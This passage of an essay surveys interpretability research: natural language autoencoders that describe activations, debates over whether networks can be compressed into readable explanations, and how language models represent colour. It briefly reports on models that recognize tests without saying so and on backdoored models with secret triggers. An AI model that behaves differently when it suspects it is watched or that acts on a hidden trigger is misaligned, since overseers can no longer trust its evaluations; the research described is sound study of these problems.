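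Removing the verbalizable part had similarly uneven effects. At each position in a range of layers, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active word directions, except those for words the model was likely to say next. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell nearly to zero. The model still judged whether a review was positive and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It also did much better on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate steps.

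They also looked at sparse autoencoder directions. Most of these were largely unrelated to the word directions and mainly handled syntax and bookkeeping. A linguist might be able to describe many of them, although a model's output seldom needs to mention them.

### From vector to paragraph and back

A list of single words is a very limited description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to write paragraphs instead. The system has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation vector as input in place of a word's vector and writes a description. The reconstructor estimates the original vector from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when this estimate is close to the original, so the English description has the same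 role as the list of feature strengths in a sparse autoencoder.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors) / (average squared distance of the originals from their mean)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the mean every time. The systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, which can still leave large errors. In the two-unit network, for example, the vectors for fur, wheels and lettering are each a distance of 1 from their mean, (0, 0). If every reconstructed vector missed its target by 0.5, the squared error would be 0.25 and the score 0.75.

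This measure does not require the description to be readable. Before this training, the researchers taught the verbalizer to imitate summaries of the preceding text, and they penalized drift from that style during the training. Some early runs that skipped the imitation step produced garbled text even as their scores rose.

The two networks might also have developed a private code in ordinary-looking English, with information hidden in the choice or order of words. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using what the descriptions meant.

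Researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, they changed "rabbit" and related words throughout a description to fit "mouse" instead. They then rebuilt vectors from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model's line then ended with a rhyme from the edited description. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions also behave compositionally in word analogies, such as those based on the relation between "king" and "queen".

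Many of the details are nevertheless invented. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that statements repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true statement from a description usually made the rebuilt vector less accurate than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

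Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the problem by adding a short final phase of training in which a language model rewarded true statements about the text and penalized false ones. Doing this throughout training instead made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. Only statements about the text can be checked, because there is no original to compare with a statement about what the model is considering.

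### Identifying a vector without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that successfully reconstructing a vector from a description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the vector. For example, "the painting to the left of the door in room 12" identifies a painting without describing what is in it. Even a false description could allow successful reconstruction if the reconstructor had learned which vector usually goes with it.

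Their objection applies to one of the method's main uses. Anthropic uses the descriptions to detect when a model recognizes that it is being tested but doesn't say so. Such descriptions became less common when researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only responded to artificial wording would change in the same way. The experiment is evidence that the state is linked to something about the tests, but it doesn't show whether "the model believes it is being tested" is the right description.

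Training also doesn't reliably turn bad descriptions into good ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) counts a description as implausible if, for example, it says that a baking recipe is about dogs. In small-scale experiments, the share of plausible descriptions rose only from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent in systems that started with implausible ones, and fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent in systems that started with more plausible ones.

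A vector can determine its text exactly even if no one understands the vector. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) describes a program trained to guess a text from its embedding, then revise the guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the original. The program recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages word for word. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) proves that different prompts give a transformer different vectors, except in vanishingly rare cases. The paper also reports recovering prompts exactly from the vectors at a single layer, by finding the token at each position that reproduced the vector there.

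These results don't settle how much of a representation can be put into words, because reconstructing the vector is too easy a test. Anyone with the model can run the prompt through it and get the vector back exactly, so the prompt would pass as a perfect description, even though someone reading it would not learn what the model had computed from it.

The same weakness affects training. Bazzani and Mossing point out that a verbalizer could satisfy the objective by repeating the original text word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions sometimes quoted sentences from the text but did not consist mainly of quotation. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, further training sometimes made the descriptions less informative about when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even as reconstruction improved.

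A test with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, gives better evidence that the descriptions convey more than the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked it to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. They gave it either the text or descriptions of four to eight activation vectors from its own reading of that text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question. So the vectors seem to contain information that the model can't report when asked, much like Polanyi's witnesses. However, the verbalizer is also a language model and might have added inferences of its own. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so these properties can be put into words.

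### Reasoning in vectors

If words leave out a lot, models might reason better without them. A model reasoning step by step normally chooses one token at a time, and each choice discards most of the information in the vector that produced it. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the model's final vector back in as the next input at each reasoning step, without first converting it to a token.

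Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2. In a logic puzzle that required searching through a network of connected statements, it got 97 per cent of answers right, compared with 77.5 per cent for a version that reasoned in words. On school mathematics it did worse, with 34 per cent against 43. Hao and colleagues suggested that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while a word commits the model to one. In 2025, *Reasoning by Superposition* gave mathematical support to this idea by proving that a two-layer transformer can search a network this way in a number of steps equal to the longest of the shortest routes between its points. The best known guarantee for reasoning in words requires far more steps.

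Showing that a model can do this is easier than showing that trained models do. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing Coconut's vectors changed its answers little, while disturbing written reasoning changed answers a lot, and that Coconut often relied on shortcuts in the test data. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) tested a related technique, feeding a model a blend of several words at once, and found that models mostly followed the most likely word in the blend. Vectors may be more useful for communication between models. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), one model passed another its stored internal data instead of text, and accuracy was a few percentage points higher.

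A gain of this kind doesn't show that the vectors contain anything that can't be put into words. A vector that represents four possible routes can be described by listing them. Words may just be a slower way to transmit the same information.

### Too long, unnamed or inexpressible?

Length alone could explain much of what the descriptions miss. A vector with 4,096 coordinates takes 16,384 bits to store at four bits each, a precision at which some models lose little accuracy. The natural language autoencoder writes at most about 500 tokens. Even if it could use any of 100,000 tokens at every position, 500 tokens would carry only about 8,300 bits, and readable English carries far less. Real activation vectors don't fill their space evenly, so they may need fewer than 16,384 bits. But one would expect a short description to score below 1 whether or not the missing information could be put into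 words.

In other cases there is no ready-made name. No single token means "prompt injection", and none of the labels on Goodfire's 23 dictionary directions mentioned rhyme, but a short phrase can describe either. Researchers can also coin terms, as the police did when they gave witnesses a set of noses. A new term needs examples or a definition. Without them, it is no more informative than a number.

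Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in activations is "unverbalizable", meaning that a model can't express it in language. Their example is a model trained to misbehave when it encounters a secret trigger. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though other techniques can detect it. This would seriously limit a method that uses a copy of the model to describe its activations. But the limit applies to the model's ability to report the information, and the trigger could be an ordinary phrase that a researcher could write down after finding it.

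The line-position curve is harder to dismiss in this way. "A twisting curve through six dimensions that represents the number of characters in the line" is a good description of what the curve is for, but a reader who knows it still can't look at six coordinates and recognize 42 characters. Polanyi's witnesses had the opposite problem, since they could recognize the face but not describe it. A short program can recognize the character count from the curve's coordinates, and anyone who can read the program can say how it works.

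## Is the difficulty of interpretation one of principle or of practice?

Nobody has a short program of that kind, or any other complete account, for most of what a language model does. Researchers may not have found one yet, or there may be none short enough for a person to use.

### Opaque to whom?

Philosophers of science encountered this problem in computer simulations before current language models existed. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know everything about the process at that time that is relevant to judging its result. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know all of this because of the kind of being they are.

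Language models seem to meet the stronger definition. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token, and a person checking one per second would need about 250 years. But the definition depends on what counts as relevant, which Humphreys noted varies. For example, one reader of a proof needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. When researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude and the answer changed from 8 to 6, they could explain the change without checking any multiplications. Humphreys also thought that an exact solution to a simulation's equations would remove the simulation's opacity, so some opacity depends on the state of mathematics.

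The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, adds that speed isn't the real obstacle, because even a simple calculation runs too fast to follow, yet people can examine it afterwards. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Algorithmic, or functional, transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing how the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

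A language model involves at least two algorithms, the one used to train it and the one it learns. Developers chose the training algorithm and can write it on a page. The learned algorithm is mostly unknown, though researchers can sometimes work one out, as they did for the modular-addition network.

Structural transparency in a transformer would require knowing which weights carry out which step of the algorithm, because the weights determine much of what code determines in an ordinary program. The code that runs a transformer is short and readable, but the same code would run a model with random weights. Run transparency is the easiest to get, because researchers can save every activation. They may also need to record the hardware, since computers round after each addition and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Someone could have a complete record of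 a run without knowing what algorithm produced it.

On Humphreys's definition, opacity depends on the person as well as the process. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning doesn't come from people's limitations. One possible source is the length of a network's description, since no one, however skilled, can give a short description of a network that has none.

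### Two strings of bits

The short program "print 01 five hundred times" reproduces a 1,000-bit string that alternates between 0 and 1. A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses has less than a one in 1,000 chance of being reproducible by a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, and how complex an object looks is not a reliable indication of it.

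People can fail to find a short description of something even when one exists, as Rule 30 shows. This system, studied by the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, starts with a row of white cells and one black cell in the middle. At each step, a cell whose left neighbour was white turns black if it or its right neighbour was black, and a cell whose left neighbour was black turns black only if it and its right neighbour were both white. The first 1,000 colours of the middle cell look like coin tosses, although this short rule produces them. Someone who had tried and failed to compress them might wrongly conclude that nobody could.

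### Knowledge of balloons

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) suspect that trained networks, like a series of coin tosses, have no short description. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They see no reason to expect a description of the trained network to be nearly as short as the code.

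There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go, and however many rules a player has learned, the remaining ones still contain a lot of useful information. Researchers also couldn't compress networks that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard benchmark, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't understand even the compressed versions.

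Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to facts about the world that no general principle implies. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. A person or network has to store such facts one by one.

This is probably right about much of the information stored in a language model. But the facts about balloons are easy to put into words and to separate. People can read a long list of unrelated facts even if it can't be compressed.

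Go is also a weaker example than it looks. AlphaZero learned Go, like chess, by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. The rules of Go, the training code and the random seed would therefore regenerate its weights, provided that the hardware repeated every step exactly. That is a very short description of a very large network, and it does nothing to explain why the network prefers one move to another. In this respect AlphaZero is more like Rule 30 than like the coin tosses. (The same trick doesn't help with a language model, because one would have to include the training text, which usually takes up more space than the weights.)

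Training can also compress what a network stores. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network first seems only to memorize its training examples, then suddenly begins to get new ones right. Its internal complexity typically falls at the same time. In the modular-addition task, a table of all 12,769 answers would take about 87,000 bits, but the rule for calculating them fits on one line. Some facts follow no rule and can't be compressed this way, but some of a network's knowledge may be far more compressible than its weights suggest.

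Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet. They suggest that researchers could also look for a proof that this is impossible, but they don't claim to have one.

### The complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, offers a proof of something similar. He treats an AI system as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function *g* that approximates it and is simple enough for people to interpret. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*. His complexity gap theorem is that if

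*K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*

then *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) for at least one input *x*. The constant *c* depends only on the choice of universal computer. The proof takes a few lines. If *g* agreed with *f* on every input, they would be the same function. The short program for *g* would then also compute *f*, although *K*(*f*) is by definition the length of the shortest program that does so.

The theorem is correct, but it adds little to the definition of *K*. It assumes that an explanation must itself predict the system's outputs, and that a single wrong prediction counts as a failure, even on an input nobody ever enters. It also concerns the shortest program with the same behaviour, which may be much smaller than the file of weights. Because *K*(*f*) is unknown for large language models, nobody knows how short an explanation has to be before the theorem applies.

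It also doesn't settle how many errors there must be or how much they matter. If someone flips bit 618 of the alternating string, an exact description has to include the position of the flipped bit, which takes about 10 more bits. The old rule is shorter and gets 999 of the 1,000 bits right. Whether the remaining error is serious depends on what bit 618 controls.

In general, Rao shows only that the worst error is at least as large as the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a system that outputs probabilities, that difference can be tiny. He nevertheless concludes that regulators can't have unrestricted capabilities, explanations that people understand and negligible error all at once. He argues that the minimum error stops being negligible once a model is complex enough, but his formula for that minimum doesn't include the model's complexity, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

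Another of Rao's theorems concerns random yes-or-no functions, which are like the coin tosses. He states that even an explanation almost as long as such a function will nearly always be wrong on at least a quarter of its inputs. This is too strong, because one could copy the first 600 coin tosses and guess 0 for the other 400. That takes little more than 600 bits and gets about 200 of the 1,000 tosses wrong, which is only a fifth. The counting in his proof works only for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the full length. Explanations that short will nearly always be wrong on at least a quarter of a random function's inputs, whereas a short rule for the damaged alternating string is nearly perfect.

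Rao's other results are more encouraging for interpretability. An explanation that only has to work near one input can be very simple. If the output changes by at most 2 for each unit of distance, a single constant is accurate to within 0.1 for every input less than 0.05 away. Real data also tend to occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. Dividing each axis of a 1,000-dimensional space into tenths gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰ boxes to describe, but data on a ten-dimensional surface might occupy only about 10¹⁰ of them. That is still a large number, though a function with a simple formula can be described without listing boxes.

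### Steps without a shortcut

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than running it step by step. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes his argument that forcing machine learning to be understandable would keep it from using the power of such processes.

Rule 30 seems to be computationally irreducible. To find the thousandth colour of the middle cell, one apparently has to work through the earlier rows. But a patient child could carry out every step and understand it completely. Interpretability researchers don't usually need to skip ahead, since they can run a model as often as they like and change its activations along the way.

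It is also unclear how much of an existing model is irreducible. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it computes a single output in a limited number of sequential steps, although long written reasoning allows many more. The modular-addition network is reducible, because ordinary arithmetic gives the same answers. Computational irreducibility also has no special connection with distributed representation, since each cell in Rule 30 stores only its own colour.

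### Readable rules and expert systems

Cheng's own argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a large language model.
2. A full explanation would be a set of readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. A set of readable rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are weaker than large language models.
5. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the first step.

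He concludes that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly those that readable rules can't capture. As evidence for the fourth step, he cites the history of expert systems, the leading approach to AI in the 1980s. Their builders interviewed specialists and turned the answers into if-then rules. The programs worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach.

The meaning of "expert system" changes between the third step and the fourth. In the third, it has to cover every possible set of readable rules, because any of them might be the explanation. The historical evidence covers only the systems that people have built. Even if all of those fell short, it doesn't follow that every possible set of readable rules would too.

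Early expert systems fell short for a reason that doesn't apply to interpretability. Their builders could use only what specialists managed to say, and, as Polanyi observed, people know more than they can tell. Interpretability researchers don't have to rely on interviews because they can examine the inside of a trained network, as Nanda and colleagues did with modular addition.

Cheng also doesn't specify how long the rules may be. A language model is already a list of readable instructions, such as "multiply these two numbers". If rules can be any length, this list qualifies, and it is exactly as capable as the model because the two are the same thing. If the rules must be short enough for a person to grasp, the argument is again about compressibility, and the failure of expert systems adds little to it.

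Cheng partly concedes that the difficulty is practical when he discusses Cook Ding, a master butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese philosophy. He allows that a thick enough manual could in theory describe the butcher's skill, but says that writing one is impossible in practice. Elsewhere he calls complete description impossible in principle, because language is discrete while a network's states are continuous. But discrete symbols can describe a continuous curve exactly, as "cos *x*" does. Language models also run on digital computers, so their states are discrete, and some models work well with only 16 possible values for each number.

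Even if the proof worked, it would show only that some capability falls outside any set of readable rules, not that every valuable capability does. Cheng himself supports interpretability research as a way to understand local causes and reduce the most dangerous blind spots.

### The record so far

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott make a more practical case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while people want an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If a model could be compressed by that factor of at least a billion, they argue, it probably didn't need to be so large. A short explanation would also omit rare cases, where safety problems often arise.

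The point about rare cases is important, but the comparison of sizes works only if an explanation has to reproduce the model. "Someone tossed a coin 1,000 times" explains the random string very well, though nobody could rebuild the string from it. Most explanations of a network likewise answer a particular question, such as why it started a new line.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that disappointed. Saliency maps, the kind of heat map that Duede distrusted, barely changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing one skill in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but the team's explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe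 the returns on this research as "roughly nonexistent".

That verdict now looks too harsh. Since then, researchers have worked out how one language model tracks its position in a line and how another adds months, and confirmed both accounts by intervention. But these are narrow skills, and a collection of such results is still far from a complete explanation of any large model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to try to understand neural networks, but to begin with patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule. Their preferred method, representation engineering, finds these patterns, which in practice are often directions in activation space, and strengthens or suppresses them. Their pessimism about detailed mechanisms is therefore compatible with the view that distributed representations have usable parts.

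Lillicrap and Kording are sceptical of comparisons with physics. Temperature and pressure summarize a gas well because its molecules are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique. The units of a trained network aren't interchangeable either, so the network may have no simple higher-level description. Researchers have to look for such a description separately for each behaviour.

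When full transparency is impossible, Creel recommends seeking whichever kind the task requires. An engineer who suspects a hardware fault needs a record of the run, while a scientist who wants to know what a network has learned needs to understand its algorithm.

### What makes an explanation good?

A partial explanation needs some standard other than completeness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that explanation involves compression, since it exploits regularities in what it explains. But they point out that a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. A good explanation has to compress in a way that helps people understand. AlphaZero's training code is another short description that doesn't do this.

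They also distinguish two ways for an explanation to be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's own. For example, one program for the alternating string prints the opposite of whatever it printed last, and another prints 0 in odd positions and 1 in even ones. Their outputs are identical, but if someone flips a bit halfway through, the first program gets every later bit wrong, while the second carries on correctly. An explanation therefore has to match the network's steps to predict the results of interventions. Rao's theorem can't distinguish the two programs, because it deals only with inputs and outputs.

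How closely the steps must match depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". A rough account may be enough to steer a model, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a much finer one. Explanations also depend on what researchers assume. Those who use a sparse autoencoder, for instance, have already assumed that features are directions and that only a few are active at once.

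By this standard, an incomplete explanation can be good, but there may still be things that no explanation would make clear to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts, meaning concepts that a network relies on and that nobody could translate into human terms. Their "weak principle of explanatory optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand most of what is important in the behaviour of such systems. They offer no argument for it and invite others to prove or refute it. (Even if it is true, it doesn't answer Duede, who asks whether a network's parts correspond to anything outside the network.)

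### What would incompressibility show?

Suppose someone proved that the shortest program that reproduces a language model's behaviour is nearly as long as the model's weights. Nobody could then hold a complete and exact account of the model in mind, and every summary would have exceptions. If every detail counted as relevant, the model would be essentially opaque to people in Humphreys's sense. A short, exact description would be impossible in principle, but people with enough time and good tools could still study a long one piece by piece.

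Such a proof would not make the model's representations qualitative. The coin tosses are incompressible and the alternating string isn't, but both consist of zeros and ones. Anyone can cut either string in half and rejoin it without loss. Swapping the 0s and 1s in either string doesn't change the pattern of which neighbours match. Stating that pattern takes one sentence for the alternating string and hundreds for the coin tosses, but a person could read either string aloud in under ten minutes. No one supposes that the coin tosses have a felt character that the alternating string lacks.

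Incompressibility also has no special link with distributed codes. A telephone directory is no more compressible when a network stores each subscriber in a separate unit than when it spreads every entry over all its units. The staircase light with ten switches is the opposite case, compressible but not decomposable. Showing that a distributed representation is indivisible requires showing how its parts affect one another, and the length of its shortest description is no evidence of that.

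## Does encoding the structure of a sensation make a representation qualitative?

Colours are a better place than coin tosses to look for felt character, because seeing red feels like something and psychologists have measured how red relates to other colours. Chalmers (1995) gave the "felt quality of redness" as an example of what he called the hard problem of consciousness, which is that perception involves experience as well as information processing. If the felt quality of red were nothing more than its relations to other colours, a network that encoded those relations might have that quality too.

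### A colour's place among other colours

Orange lies between red and yellow, and is more like either of them than like blue. A quality space is a map of such relations, with similar sensations close together. According to quality-space theory, a sensation's place on this map makes it one quality rather than another.

The philosopher Austen Clark based his version of the theory on how similar people judge their own sensations to be. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, objects that people judge their sensations less reliably than they judge the things in front of them, and that nobody else can check those judgements. Rosenthal instead builds the map from discrimination. An experimenter finds pairs of colours that a person can only just tell apart, then works outwards from one colour to the next. The smallest number of these just noticeable steps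 between two colours measures how different they are. If red is 20 steps from orange, orange is 15 from yellow and red is 35 from yellow, then orange lies between red and yellow.

People can respond to differences between sensations that they don't consciously experience. Rosenthal cites experiments in which people judged two slightly different colours to be identical, yet responded to the difference when matching colours. He concludes that sensations can have qualities people aren't conscious of. Experience can also be imprecise. *Modeling Mental Qualities* gives the example of something seen from the corner of the eye that looks red but no particular shade of red, and argues that a single point on the map can't represent this experience.

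Fleming and Shea (2024) describe the hypothesis that these structural relations make up part of what an experience is like. In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner distinguishes two stronger claims. One is that structure is all anyone can know about what an experience is like. The other is that experiences have no features apart from their structure. A network with the right structure would be a serious candidate for felt quality only if something like the second claim were true.

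### What text teaches about colour

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tests whether models trained only on text encode any of this structure. It locates 18 common English colour terms in CIELAB, a space whose three coordinates stand for lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow. Distances in CIELAB roughly match how different colours look. The paper then compares how similar the terms are in CIELAB with how similar their vectors are in BERT and two other language models.

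For colour terms in randomly chosen sentences, BERT's best layer had a rank correlation of 0.26 with CIELAB. At that level, BERT and CIELAB would rank two randomly chosen pairs of colours in the same order of similarity about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours' positions, no significant correlation remained. But fastText, an older program that gives each word a single vector, reached 0.23, so simple facts about which words occur together account for much of the structure.

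Larger models did much better when researchers asked them about colours directly. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues had three GPT models rate how similar pairs of stimuli were. For colours, the models received only web colour codes, such as #FF0000 for red. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, and between 0.42 and 0.57 for consonants, taste and timbre. The models also rated notes an octave apart as unusually similar, as Western listeners do.

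Each prompt included three real human ratings as examples, and the models could have seen some of the older data in training. Having seen the data can't explain the results for pitch and consonants, because Marjieh and colleagues collected those data themselves. GPT-4 had also learned from images, but its advantage over the other models was about as large for pitch as for colour, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute the advantage to better training on text. However, *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that when rating how strongly words relate to each sense, GPT models differed from people more than people differed from one another.

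A correlation can be high even when individual colours match poorly. Kawakita and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, therefore tried to match colours without labels. They used similarity ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision, 257 people with red-green colour blindness, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A program took two tables of ratings and searched for the pairing of colours that made the tables agree best. After 500 attempts, the researchers kept the pairing with the smallest mismatch and only then checked how many colours were paired with themselves.

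| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB (amounts of red, green and blue light) | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Random matching would get about 1 per cent of the colours right. GPT-4's correlation was only slightly higher than CIELAB's, but it matched 85 colours while CIELAB matched 4. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 could reproduce human colour relations in detail, and that it wasn't simply calculating distances in one of the two standard colour spaces.

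The match between GPT-4's colour ratings and those of people with typical vision is not evidence that GPT-4 sees colours. Colour-blind people's ratings matched those of people with typical vision for only 7.5 per cent of colours, so by this test GPT-4 was far more like a typical person than they were. Yet red-green colour-blind people certainly have visual experiences, which means the test measures something other than whether colours feel like anything.

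### Colour inside current models

The GPT studies examined what models answered, not what their activation vectors were like. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, looked inside five text-only models as they read descriptions such as "dark green". At each layer they compared the similarities between the vectors with those between the colours in CIELAB, using a score of 1 for a perfect match. The best scores were only 0.20 to 0.26, and they fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the final layer. (These figures are for samples of 122 descriptions, since the score depends on how many items one compares.)

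In three of the five models, the best match was at layer 0, where the model has looked up each token's vector but not yet processed it. The match was several times better for descriptions that contained a basic colour term, such as "bright red", than for others, such as "dull teal". Shared words may explain part of this. "Dark green" and "light green" share a word, which makes their vectors similar, and they also name similar colours.

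Vectors can contain the information even when comparing them whole gives a low score. A probe on layer 6 of Mistral 7B could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy. The vectors also hold a great deal of information unrelated to how a colour looks, and a comparison of whole vectors includes all of it.

Loyola and colleagues also found that the models' colour similarities agreed fairly well across languages, especially in the early layers. They conclude that text-only models share a geometry of colour language, not of colour perception. That fits their results, although CIELAB, which did far worse than GPT-4 in the matching experiment, is an imperfect standard for human perception.

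Image models receive colours directly, as pixel values. Goodfire cites several studies in which such models place colours on smooth surfaces organized by hue, saturation and lightness. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compares eleven image models with a description of human colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. The description has 86 overlapping categories, so a colour can be partly red and partly dark red. Igali and Shamoi showed each model shaded spheres in 330 standard colours and correlated the model's similarities between colours with those in the naming data.

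Colours with similar names usually look similar too, so a model would agree somewhat with the naming data even if it encoded only how far apart colours look. Igali and Shamoi removed this effect with a partial correlation controlling for CIELAB distance. Suppose a model's similarities correlate at 0.67 with the naming data, and both correlate at 0.6 with CIELAB distance. The partial correlation is then (0.67 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²), or about 0.48.

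Two masked autoencoders, networks that learn by filling in missing parts of pictures, had the highest partial correlations, about 0.46. None of the other nine models exceeded 0.28. So the models closest to human colour naming had learned without any words, perhaps because rebuilding a picture requires information about its colours. But the result depends on the standard used. Igali and Shamoi report that Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with people's judgements of similarity, and that CLIP, which learns from captions, seemed to come closest.

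Colour words seem to affect how models that combine pictures and text represent colour. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that all the models it tested shared 21 basic colour terms and chose between colour names mainly by hue. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), a model's representations of 100 hues evenly spaced around a colour wheel formed a closed loop, but the hues that people call green were bunched together.

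### Ninety-three teaspoons

Even if a network's colour space matched a person's perfectly, the claim that they share a structure would face a problem that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 for any claim that something has a certain structure. As Kleiner explains, any collection with the right number of members can have any structure, because we can always define a relation that arranges the members into that structure.

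For example, we could assign each of 93 teaspoons to one of the 93 colours that Kawakita and colleagues used, and define the "distance" between two spoons as people's judgement of how dissimilar their assigned colours are. The spoons would then have the structure of human colour space. If having a structure only means that some such relation exists, any 93 objects have this one, so attributing it to the spoons implies only that there are 93 of them.

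The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers chose a similarity measure before comparing anything, and the comparison could fail, as it did for CIELAB. But real relations are also easy to arrange. We could hang the spoons from a ceiling so that their distances in centimetres matched the distances between their colours in CIELAB, and nobody would think that the spoons therefore experienced colour.

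A structuralist can accept that most things with the relational structure of a sensation feel nothing. Felt qualities might still consist only of relations, just as a sonnet consists only of words even though most collections of words aren't sonnets. But then something besides the structure must explain why some things with that structure have experiences and others don't.

Kleiner's solution is to require a link between the relation and something that people experience. Two shades of red look similar, for instance, and if one of them turned blue, that felt similarity would disappear. He counts a relation as part of the structure of experience only if some experienced feature of this kind survives every change that preserves the relation. This rules out the spoons, because they have no experiences. But since the test presupposes experience, it can't show that a network has any. Kleiner thinks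 the problem is especially hard for non-human systems. We can show another person which experience we mean by pointing at something red, but he doubts that this would work with a language model, because language models don't use language as we do.

Other replies also add something to bare structure. Kleiner reports that Lyre appeals to the sense organs, which carry spatial and temporal relations from the world into the brain. Chalmers counts only natural relations. Both replies help explain how a structure inside a system could be about colours, but the hanging spoons already have natural relations in space.

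### Swapped colours

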